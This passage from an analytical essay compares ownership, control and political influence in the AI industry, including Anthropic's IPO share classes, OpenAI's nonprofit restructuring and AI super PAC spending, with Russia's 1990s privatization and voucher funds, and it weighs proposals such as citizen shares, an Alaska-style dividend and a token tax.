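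People still have a good deal to lose if AI replaces them. Many Russian workers were already barely needed in their factories, and they went months without pay. Most kept their jobs, partly because politicians pressed companies not to dismiss them. This political pressure gave workers some protection when their work did not, but it did more to save jobs than to get wages paid.

Russian workers also recovered. After the ruble collapsed in 1998, imports became expensive, Russian factories had more orders, and employers needed more labor. Over the next few years, most employers paid the back wages they owed, and real wages rose quickly. In an economy where AI did nearly all the work, a boom would not have this effect, because companies would meet the extra demand with more AI.

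## Insider access, weak rules and speed in the AI industry

People who could no longer earn much from work would depend on what they own or on taxes on owners, so it matters who owns the leading AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. In both companies, founders, employees and invited investors got most of the shares before the public could buy any.

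### Buying in before the public

Private companies choose their investors, and American law excludes most people by limiting private share sales mainly to institutions and to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have over $1 million apart from their home. When Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, the buyers included Fidelity, funds affiliated with BlackRock, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the pension plan of Ontario's teachers. Eight months later, new investors bought shares at a valuation of $965 billion. Fortune (2026) described the competition for older shares, sold privately by their holders, as "rabid".

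The table shows what $1,000 invested at each stage was worth at the end of the first day of public trading, when Anthropic shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Amazon had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports the conversion prices. The figure for May and June 2026 comes from *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

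| Buyer | Price per share | Value of $1,000 after the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, through notes from 2023 and 2024 | $2.09 or $5.05 | $46,400 or $19,200 |
| Private investors, May and June 2026 | $58.90 | $1,650 |
| Buyers in the public offering | $83 | $1,170 |
| Anyone buying at the close | $97 | $1,000 |

Amazon and Google gained the most of any outside investors in Anthropic. Together they have invested about $51 billion and have a paper gain of roughly $260 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

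Some of this gain was a reward for risk. An investor who put $1,000 into each of 46 startups on Amazon's best terms, and lost everything on 45 of them, would still have broken even. By contrast, Russians who got Gazprom shares cheaply because they could bid in the right region took no extra risk.

Individual investors could buy at most 1.7 percent of Anthropic in its public offering. The shares offered were only about 8.5 percent of the company's total. Up to 20 percent of them were for individuals, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Anthropic (2026) put the offering at 1.127 billion shares, which cost buyers about $93.5 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it was the largest public offering ever, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

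Many more people own a little of it through pension funds or shares in Amazon and Google. That doesn't spread ownership very far, because the richest 10% of American households hold about 90% of household-owned shares, by the Federal Reserve's estimates.

Employees earned shares as part of their pay and could sell 10 percent of them on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Each of the seven co-founders had about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price. They have promised to give most of this money away.

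### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has separated voting rights from profits to an unusual degree. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
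| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Other employees | A few specific matters | No |

The members of Anthropic's trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and their job is to hold it to its public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

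Anthropic's founders together own about 10 percent of the company. If they moved $1 from it to a business of their own, they would lose 10 cents on their shares and gain 90 cents overall, by the same arithmetic that Kraakman and colleagues applied to Russian owners. There is no sign that they have done this, and it would be much riskier than it was in Russia because securities law requires American companies to publish their dealings with insiders and Delaware's courts apply the duty of loyalty broadly.

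Amazon and Google have a similar conflict of interest because they both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Google overcharged Anthropic by $1 billion, it would gain $1 billion as the supplier and lose $134 million on its 13.4 percent stake. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much it uses. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces that take a fee on each sale. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she headed the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared.

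Russian oil companies sold their output through separate trading firms, and their shareholders had to guess where the money went. By contrast, Anthropic's investors can read the totals in the prospectus, and neither supplier's shares give it a vote on the terms. But a company that can't run without its suppliers' chips may have to accept a deal it knows is poor.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up

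OpenAI's restructuring is the closest the industry has come to a disputed privatization. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

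To raise money, OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control in 2019. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and later ones had lower caps. Whatever the company made beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

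In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its old claim for 26 percent of the new company, plus a warrant that would give it more shares if the company's value rose far enough. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, held about 27 percent, worth around $135 billion according to The Decoder. At that price, the whole company was worth about $500 billion and the nonprofit's shares about $130 billion. Employees and other investors held most of the rest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly took no shares.

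It's hard to say whether a 26 percent stake was a fair price for the nonprofit's earlier claim on profits above the caps, because the two pay off in different circumstances. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the caps let investors and employees collect $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. It leaves out the warrant.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
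|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new shares are safer, but the old claim was worth far more if OpenAI succeeded on the scale it hoped for. If the only possible totals were $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the old claim would be better as long as the chance of $10 trillion was above about 4 percent.

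Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. At the October 2025 valuation, half would have been worth $120 billion more than the stake the nonprofit received. OpenAI replied to such concerns that the change would let it raise the capital its mission required. If investors would have refused to put in much more money under the caps on their returns, the company might have been worth far less. Elon Musk and other investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, but the board turned them down. The nonprofit ended up with shares worth more than that bid and kept formal control.

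Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the exchange, while California depended more on OpenAI. In its agreement with the company, the California Attorney General (2025) accepted OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was financially fair to the nonprofit, and recorded that the office was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told it. Neither state's terms gave a value for the nonprofit's old claim.

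The two states did obtain real concessions:

- Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

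The terms are weaker for the nonprofit's own directors. They can give up the special shares that carry control, and only two of them have to stay off the company's board. Those who sit on both boards must take annual training, from outside lawyers and the company's own compliance officer, on to whom they owe loyalty.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Its board had tried once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The Russian government was in a similar position in 1991, when it legally owned companies but their managers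 and workers could bring them to a halt. OpenAI's employees had power because they were hard to replace, so AI that could do their research would weaken that power.

Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI over its move away from its original purpose. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was a serious defeat for critics of the restructuring, but it does not establish the value of what the nonprofit gave up.

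The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the same figures. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned. It had held the shares for only two months, so its 2025 giving is weak evidence of how much it will eventually give.

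### Building a company and buying one

Defenders of the AI companies can object that the comparison is unfair. The new owners of Yukos paid a fraction of what its oil fields and wells were worth, after Soviet workers had spent decades developing them. When seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic in January 2021, there was no Claude for them to take over. Investors have since put in $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and could have lost it. Customers chose to buy the product, and spent $16.8 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026.

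A low price also hurts different people in the two cases. If a government sells shares worth $200 million for $100 million, the public loses $100 million. If a startup sells new shares for half of what they're worth, its existing owners bear the loss, and they agreed to the sale.

Critics reply that the founders built on what other people had made or paid for. Governments in Canada, Britain and the United States funded research on neural networks for decades, including years when few companies were interested. The American government has also been a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though $200 million is only about 1 percent of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter.

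AI companies also trained their models on enormous amounts of text, and most of the writers received nothing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement was large for a copyright case but equal to about 0.1 percent of the company's value a year later. The judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no payment to the author.

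Using published research doesn't make the AI companies much like the oligarchs. Anyone could read the papers, and Anthropic's use of them left as much for everyone else, while only one owner can pump the oil from a field. The critics have a better case on training data. A novelist still has the novel after a company trains on it, but may lose income to a model that writes similar books. Even so, the writers' complaint is about payment for their work, and few of them could have built the model themselves.

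The Russian case also makes the contrast less sharp, because the oligarchs made much of their money after they bought their stakes.

The objection is convincing against the charge that AI founders simply took public property, though OpenAI's nonprofit is a doubtful case. It is much less relevant to concerns about power, because an owner who earned $20 billion by building something useful can finance as many election campaigns as one who acquired the same fortune through a rigged auction.

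### Money in American elections

American law lets a super PAC, a kind of political committee, raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes candidates who want strict AI laws. Its initial backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta created its own super PACs. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor more AI safeguards.

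A successful campaign for the House of Representatives usually costs a few million dollars, so $100 million could affect dozens of races. That sum is half a percent of the value of one Anthropic co-founder's shares at the offering price. Lobbying costs even less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Meta spent about $24 million.

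Much of the AI industry favored a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, which needed no vote in Congress. Hellman thought early winners had the most influence over decisions like this, made away from elections. But Trump had his own reasons, including competition with China, and the donations don't show that anyone bought the order.

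AI companies differ from the captor firms in Hellman's survey in two important ways. Those firms paid officials privately, while most of the AI companies' political spending is legal and public, although some political nonprofits can hide their donors. The AI companies also disagree with one another about regulation, so their spending partly cancels out, except where their interests coincide, for example in keeping taxes on AI profits low.

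Some executives say they don't want power concentrated. When OpenAI filed for a public offering in June 2026, Altman argued for distributing AI broadly rather than leaving it to a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He may be sincere, but his argument doesn't commit OpenAI to any action.

### The White House accord

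On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Despite its name, the accord covers AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

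The companies therefore have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. Financial audits have a similar weakness, since companies pay the firms that check them, but the law sets the accounting rules and punishes auditors who help with fraud. The accord's deadlines are promises, and a company that misses one probably breaks no law unless it has misled investors or customers. Poland's securities commission, by contrast, could punish a broker first and leave the broker to appeal.

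Voluntary rules are also fragile when companies are racing each other. If a company delays a model by three months to test it carefully and a rival skips the test, the careful company may lose customers for good. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow its own development unless the whole industry does. A binding rule would solve this problem for companies that want to be careful, because it would slow their rivals too.

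OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter, although it covers only one company. Neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. California could ask for these terms because OpenAI needed its consent. Most AI companies aren't controlled by a charity and have never needed such consent.

### Investment and the law at different speeds

Delaware's review of OpenAI lasted from October 2024 to October 2025, which is not slow for such a complicated case. Officials were judging the company's price while its valuation more than tripled, from $157 billion to about $500 billion. Musk first sued in February 2024, and by the time the jury ruled, Fortune reported OpenAI's latest valuation as $852 billion.

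Other legal questions have taken longer. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, from the writers' group Authors Alliance, reports that this suit and related ones were still pending in November 2026. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the European Union adopted it in 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway between those dates, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely considered.

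Delay matters because ownership becomes harder to change as it spreads. A court that found fault with an AI company's early share deals could still award damages, but much of the cost would fall on pension funds and individuals who bought shares later at full price. Russia's voucher program was hard to stop for a similar reason.

In Russia, though, the government set the pace and could have held fewer auctions, whereas no government set the timetable for AI investment, and investors can slow it themselves. For example, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After weak demand, it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and delayed its public offering until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

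Fast growth can also unseat the early leaders. In the autumn of 2025, investors valued OpenAI at almost three times Anthropic's value, but by the following summer they valued Anthropic more highly. This rivalry spreads ownership less than it seems to, because some companies profit whichever lab wins. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI and also bought Anthropic shares in November 2025, while Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry and invested $10 billion in Anthropic.

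### How close the parallels are

American courts, disclosure rules and share markets are far stronger than Russia's were in the 1990s, which makes theft from shareholders much harder. But these institutions mostly protect people who already own something. A worker with no shares gains little from accurate disclosure, and could lose a job to a company that treats all its investors fairly. The ratings below therefore separate the rules that protect owners from the rules that limit what AI companies do to everyone else.

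| Condition in 1990s Russia | In the AI industry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well-placed people got shares early and cheaply | Partial | Outsiders couldn't buy, but early investors took real risks |
| Private owners took over a claim held for the public | Partial | It happened at OpenAI, where the nonprofit kept 26 percent and formal control |
| Insiders bought existing state companies for too little | Absent | The founders started new companies |
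| Controllers owned only a small part of the profits | Close | Anthropic's founders have 50.1 percent of general votes and about 10 percent of the shares |
| Controllers could rob other shareholders | Absent | Courts, published accounts and regulators make this risky |
| Rich owners influenced the rules | Partial | Their spending is large, but mostly legal and public, and they disagree |
| The state couldn't enforce limits on powerful companies | Partial | The American government is able to enforce rules but has relied on promises |
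| Ownership changed faster than the law | Close | Valuations multiplied while reviews and lawsuits were still under way |

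## Whether equal shares stay widely held

A government worried about who owns AI companies could give every citizen an equal share of them. Russia did something similar with its privatization vouchers, and almost all citizens collected theirs. By the end of the program, more than two-fifths of Russians had sold their vouchers or given them away. Most of the others had shares that paid them little and gave them no influence over the companies.

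### What people did with their vouchers

The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* and a 1995 World Bank book on the program both report poll results from June 1994. The figures are consistent, probably because they come from the same poll.

| What people did with the voucher | Percent |
|---|---|
| Sold it for cash | 30 |
| Exchanged it for shares in a voucher fund | 28 |
| Exchanged it for shares in a company | 18 |
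| Gave it away | 12 |
| Nothing yet | 12 |

Many families had good reason to sell a share of an unfamiliar factory for a little money right away. According to Novokmet and colleagues, households' financial assets, mostly savings accounts, came to 70 to 80 percent of national income in 1990. Inflation of about 1,500 percent in 1992 and 900 percent in 1993 then made those savings almost worthless. McLaughlin's *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* quotes a Moscow pensioner who took cash for his voucher after his friends had invested theirs in a company that disappeared. A postal worker put all his family's vouchers into a construction firm and never heard from it again.

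The price of a voucher rose from about 4,000 rubles (roughly $9) in early 1993 to 42,000 rubles (roughly $22) in June 1994. People who sold early got less, but a family that needed money in 1993 couldn't wait a year to see whether the price would rise.

ARKA's *The Worth of Voucher* (2007), a commentary from the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, estimates what one voucher could have been worth by 2007 if its owner had exchanged it for shares in a leading company.

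| Shares bought with one voucher | Value in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Gazprom, bought in the Mari El region | $60,000 |
| Unified Energy Systems, the electricity monopoly | $600–800 |
| Norilsk Nickel | About $650 |
| Gazprom, bought in Moscow | $500 |
| Surgutneftegaz | $100 |

These were some of the best investments available, and the Russian stock market was booming in 2007. Yet apart from the lucky buyers in places like Mari El, even the winners had made only about a month's average pay. Most people never had a realistic chance to buy such shares, and according to the commentary, those who sold their vouchers had made no great mistake.

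### What went wrong in the funds

Russia's voucher funds worked much like the Czech ones, pooling citizens' vouchers to bid for companies. By mid-1994, Russia had more than 640 such funds.

Some funds were frauds. In February 1993, the sponsors of one in St. Petersburg vanished with at least 300,000 vouchers. Honest funds had serious problems too. The World Bank book describes funds that spent 3 to 10 percent of their assets on advertising, including one that offered investors a chance to win a luxury apartment in Moscow. The postal service lost thousands of the vouchers that people mailed in.

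Most fund managers charged the legal maximum of 10 percent of assets a year. The accounting rules valued the assets far below their market price, so the fee was probably 3 or 4 percent of market value. Even at 4 percent a year, a fund that earned nothing on its investments would lose a third of its assets to fees in ten years.

Taxes made this worse. Suppose a fund bought shares for 10,000 rubles ($22.47) in January 1993 and sold them for 20,000 rubles ($10.31) in June 1994. It had lost more than half of its money in dollars, but it still owed 3,800 rubles in tax on its profit in rubles.

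Shareholders wanted dividends quickly, and some funds had promised payouts of several hundred percent. To pay them, some managers sold their funds' most promising investments. Others paid existing shareholders with money from new ones, which could continue only as long as new people kept joining.

The funds also had to buy in a hurry. The largest, First Voucher Fund, had about 4.5 million shareholders. Its head admitted in The Moscow Times' *Voucher Funds Lost in Sell-Off Shuffle* that around 70 percent of its stocks were hard to sell. He wished he had bought nothing until May 1994, when oil companies began to come up for sale.

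People were still looking for their money many years later. In HSE's *You Ask, We Answer* (2011), a Russian financial advice column, one reader asked what had happened to a fund called Torgovye Zaly, in which her family had held shares since December 1992. She was told that the authorities had opened a criminal case and that she could claim compensation, generally up to 10,000 rubles. Another reader's fund had never paid a dividend, and nobody traded its shares.

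Alfa-Capital, one of the largest funds, survived and stayed widely held, but its owners benefited very little. Dementiev (2020), in *Unit Investment Funds in Modern Russia*, found that it still had more than a million investors in 2019, nearly all of them former voucher holders. Their average holding was worth about 1,900 rubles, or $30, which was less than an average day's pay. Over the previous fifteen years, the value of a unit in the fund had risen 61 percent while consumer prices had tripled. Dementiev suspects that many of the investors had forgotten about their units or couldn't be bothered to cash them in.

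### The survey of 148 funds

A fund with large enough stakes might have forced companies to treat their shareholders better. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, surveyed 148 funds, which made up 69 percent of the industry by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. The funds tried to influence these companies by taking board seats and offering services. But insiders controlled most of the companies, and the funds rarely replaced a manager or forced major changes.

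One reason was that the funds owned so little. galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, a web page summarizing data on the funds, reports that they collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but held only 5.7 percent of the shares in privatized companies. Insiders had bought shares cheaply in closed sales, while the funds had to bid at open auctions. If every voucher had bought the same number of shares, people who gave theirs to a fund would have had about four times as many shares. More than half of the funds' stakes were below 5 percent of a company, according to galbithink's *Russian Voucher Funds*.

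Fund managers also knew little about what their funds owned. Galbithink's *Access to Enterprise Financial Data* reports that almost half of the managers in the survey received regular financial data from only some of their companies or from none. A third rated the data's accuracy as poor, and fewer than 1 percent rated it as good.

Voucher funds had difficulty buying more shares. In galbithink's *Sellers of Shares to Voucher Funds*, 43.5 percent of funds said company managers prevented workers from selling, and 27.8 percent had trouble getting managers to register shares they had already bought. A worker who couldn't sell to an outsider might still be able to sell to the manager, who could pay a low price because there was little competition.

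### Too many people in between

Ellerman (2002), in *Russia: Thoughts on the Privatization Debates A Decade Later*, blames the number of intermediaries between the citizen and the factory. Citizens were supposed to control the fund's board, which controlled a management firm, which controlled the boards of hundreds of companies, which controlled those companies' managers. If each of these four groups took 20 percent of the money that reached it, the citizen would receive 41 cents of every dollar. Western countries had spent decades building institutions to limit such losses, and Ellerman doubted that even they had fully succeeded.

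Ellerman wanted employees to own their companies. Workers could at least see what their managers were doing, but Russia's program let each worker sell separately. Suppose a share is worth $10 while the workers hold a majority and $2 once the manager does, and the manager offers $5. The workers do best if they all keep their shares. But a worker who expects the others to sell can sell too and get $5, or refuse and be left with a share worth $2. Ellerman says managers also withheld wages, which made the offer harder to refuse.

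Specialists in employee ownership had proposed a way for workers to hold their shares and make decisions together. According to Ellerman, the privatization agency and its Western advisers repeatedly rejected it because they wanted worker ownership to be temporary. Ellerman was involved in this dispute, and he bases his view that such companies would have suffered less theft partly on what he saw in Russia rather than on a systematic comparison. His explanation of why workers sold their shares is still convincing.

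### Why apartments were different

Russia gave away housing with much better results. From 1992, tenants could take ownership of their state apartments for free. Many waited until the late 1990s or the 2000s, some because they worried about repair bills or a return to communism. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that private housing was worth less than 50 percent of national income in 1990, about 250 percent in 2008–09 and about 200 percent in 2015. After 1990, households' recorded financial assets never rose much above 70 percent of national income, even at the height of the stock market boom, and were often below 50 percent.

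Tenants knew roughly what their apartments were worth and could use them without a manager. They also had to live somewhere, so few could sell for quick cash. Ellerman adds that the law recognized rights people already had in practice. If the government had auctioned the apartments, as some reformers wanted to do with companies, many tenants would have ended up renting from a new landlord.

The figures don't show how evenly Russians owned this housing, and part of the increase came from rising prices. The gift was also unequal, because a family in a large Moscow apartment received far more than one in a small provincial town. But unlike the vouchers, it left a great many people with something valuable.

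### Wealth that never reached the shareholders

Novokmet and colleagues estimate that Russians' financial wealth abroad equaled 85 percent of national income in 2015, about as much as all the financial assets that households held inside Russia.

Their estimate starts with money missing from the balance of payments, the official record of a country's dealings with the rest of the world. In 2010, for example, Russia had a surplus of $67 billion, but its recorded savings abroad rose by only $58 billion, so $9 billion was missing. They then added transactions that the central bank considered fictitious. An exporter who sells oil for $100 might report a price of $80 and have the buyer pay the other $20 into an offshore account.

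They added up these sums for every year and assumed that the money already abroad grew as fast as the Russian economy. The low estimate of 55 percent assumes it grew 2 percentage points more slowly each year, and the high estimate of 100 percent assumes it grew 2 points faster. An earlier study by Zucman used foreign bank deposits and also found that Russians held about half of their financial wealth abroad.

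Neither method identifies who owned the money. Some owners had emigrated, and some of the money probably returned to Russia as "foreign" investment. But ordinary voucher holders had no way to underreport oil exports, so most of the money almost certainly belonged to people who controlled or influenced companies. When they sent profits offshore, the other shareholders kept the same percentage of a company that was worth less. A law against selling vouchers would not have prevented this.

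### AI shares for every citizen

In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large American companies give 2.5 percent of their value in shares every year to a national fund, which would distribute shares and money to all adult citizens. Anthropic's contribution for one year would be worth about $140 per American adult at the company's offering price. Such payments would matter much more if AI companies earned a large part of national income.

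Altman expected some people to sell their future payments for cash, and suggested that the government make such deals unenforceable. This would prevent the kind of early sale that many Russians made. But it would also prevent sales by people with urgent medical bills, who may need $10,000 now much more than $500 a year for life. People could still sell shares they had already received, and those who had lost their jobs would probably sell first.

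The United States already has a small program of this kind. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into stock index funds for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. The firms that run the funds vote the shares, so the children gain wealth but no vote in the companies. Even if citizens voted their shares themselves, they would not control a company like Anthropic, whose founders hold a majority of the general votes.

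Shares that people already own are hard to cancel, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but a later government could easily stop handing out new shares. The first transfer therefore needs to happen while workers still have enough leverage to demand it. After that, their claim would depend more on the courts.

### Alaska's dividend

A public fund could hold the shares on everyone's behalf and pay each citizen a dividend. Alaska voters created such a fund in 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through the state's new pipeline. They amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which is now worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each resident. Since 1982 the fund has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend.

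These claims have stayed equal for more than forty years. Residents can't sell their right to future dividends, because it depends on living in Alaska, and the dividend is the same regardless of age or wealth.

But the dividend itself was easy to cut. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and relied heavily on oil revenue. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker used a veto to cut the 2016 dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but doesn't guarantee anyone a dividend, and politicians now set the amount each year. In 2025 they paid $1,000, although the old formula would have produced well over $3,000.

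This happened even though the dividend was very popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters had opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. The legislature could have closed more of the budget gap with an income tax, which would have fallen mainly on people with high pay. A dividend cut of $1,000 per person takes 10 percent of the income of a family of four that earns $40,000, but 2 percent if the family earns $200,000.

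Alaskans had jobs as well as votes when this happened. People who depended on an AI dividend for most of their income would have more reason to defend it, but fewer ways to pressure the government. Alaska's experience suggests they should get the dividend written into the constitution, along with the fund, while they still have leverage from both their jobs and their votes.

Alaska also had an easier start, since it owned the land with the oil under it. A government that wanted AI shares would have to buy them or tax the companies, and then decide how to vote them. When the American government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. That kept politicians from running Intel, but it also meant that public ownership did little to check its management.

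### Taxes on AI use

A tax would not require the government to own anything. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer bought. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

The argument for a new tax uses a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. It gives the largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing labor:

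(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and capital's share rises from 40 to 80 percent, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of GDP to about 17 percent.

A token tax would be hard to collect because an AI company could underreport its tokens. Data center owners would check the count from outside. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway has done with oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. *Position* concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to use the first two methods reliably. A business that ran a free model on its own computers might avoid the tax altogether.

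The proposal also exempts AI that businesses use to produce other things, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced 100 office workers with AI would pay no token tax on that AI. One of the main arguments for taxing automation is that companies shouldn't save on tax by replacing people, and this version would do little to prevent those savings.

*Position* argues that governments should pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also suggests waiting to apply the taxes until AI has transformed the economy, so that they don't hold back innovation. A government could do both by passing a law now that takes effect when AI profits reach a certain level. But by then, AI companies would have a lot of money to spend on getting it repealed.

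A tax also gives nobody a personal claim to the money. The revenue could pay for dividends or schools, but a later government could spend it on the army.

| | Individual shares | Public fund | Tax on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people sell their claim? | Yes, unless the law prevents it | No | They have no personal claim |
| Who votes the shares? | Citizens, or the firms that manage their accounts | The government or the fund's managers | There are no shares |
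| Who can cancel it? | Politicians can stop new grants but can't easily take existing shares | Politicians can cut the dividend unless the constitution protects it | Politicians can repeal it |
| Must it come before workers lose leverage? | Yes, for the first transfer | Yes, including protection for the dividend | Yes, and it needs political support afterward |

### The case against public ownership

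Critics of public ownership can point out that politicians have used state companies to win votes. A fund that owned a large part of the AI industry would tempt them to do the same. They could press it to invest in a friend's company or to keep a data center open in a politically important district. Some would steal from it. According to the U.S. Justice Department, officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund.

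A more serious objection, which applies even to honest governments, is that paying everyone a dividend from AI profits might turn voters against safety rules they would otherwise want. A rule that cut those profits by 10 percent would also cut the dividend by 10 percent. The government would also be regulating the companies whose profits funded the dividends it had promised.

Taking shares from companies could also discourage investment. If a company gave up 2.5 percent of its shares every year under Altman's proposal, its original owners would have only about 60 percent of it after twenty years. Investors would expect this and pay less for new shares. Some companies would probably move abroad.

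These objections are strongest against a fund that owns large stakes in a few AI companies and directs them. A fund that bought small stakes in thousands of companies around the world at market prices would avoid most of these objections. Norway's oil fund works roughly like this and has made the country much richer. But such a fund would give citizens an income from AI while leaving control of the AI companies with the people who already have it.

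## Whether owners or the state end up in control

Owning an AI company would bring little lasting power if a government could take the company away or dictate how to run it. Guriev and Sonin (2007) recount in *Dictators and Oligarchs* that, of the seven bankers Boris Berezovsky boasted about in 1996, one had lost his influence by 2007, two had gone into exile and one was in prison. Wealth in Russia was still very concentrated, but its owners no longer told the government what to do.

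### Putin's terms

Most of the oligarchs supported Vladimir Putin when he ran for president in 2000. Guriev and Sonin explain that the oligarchs had profited from the disorder of the 1990s but by then had large companies to protect, and Putin promised law and order.

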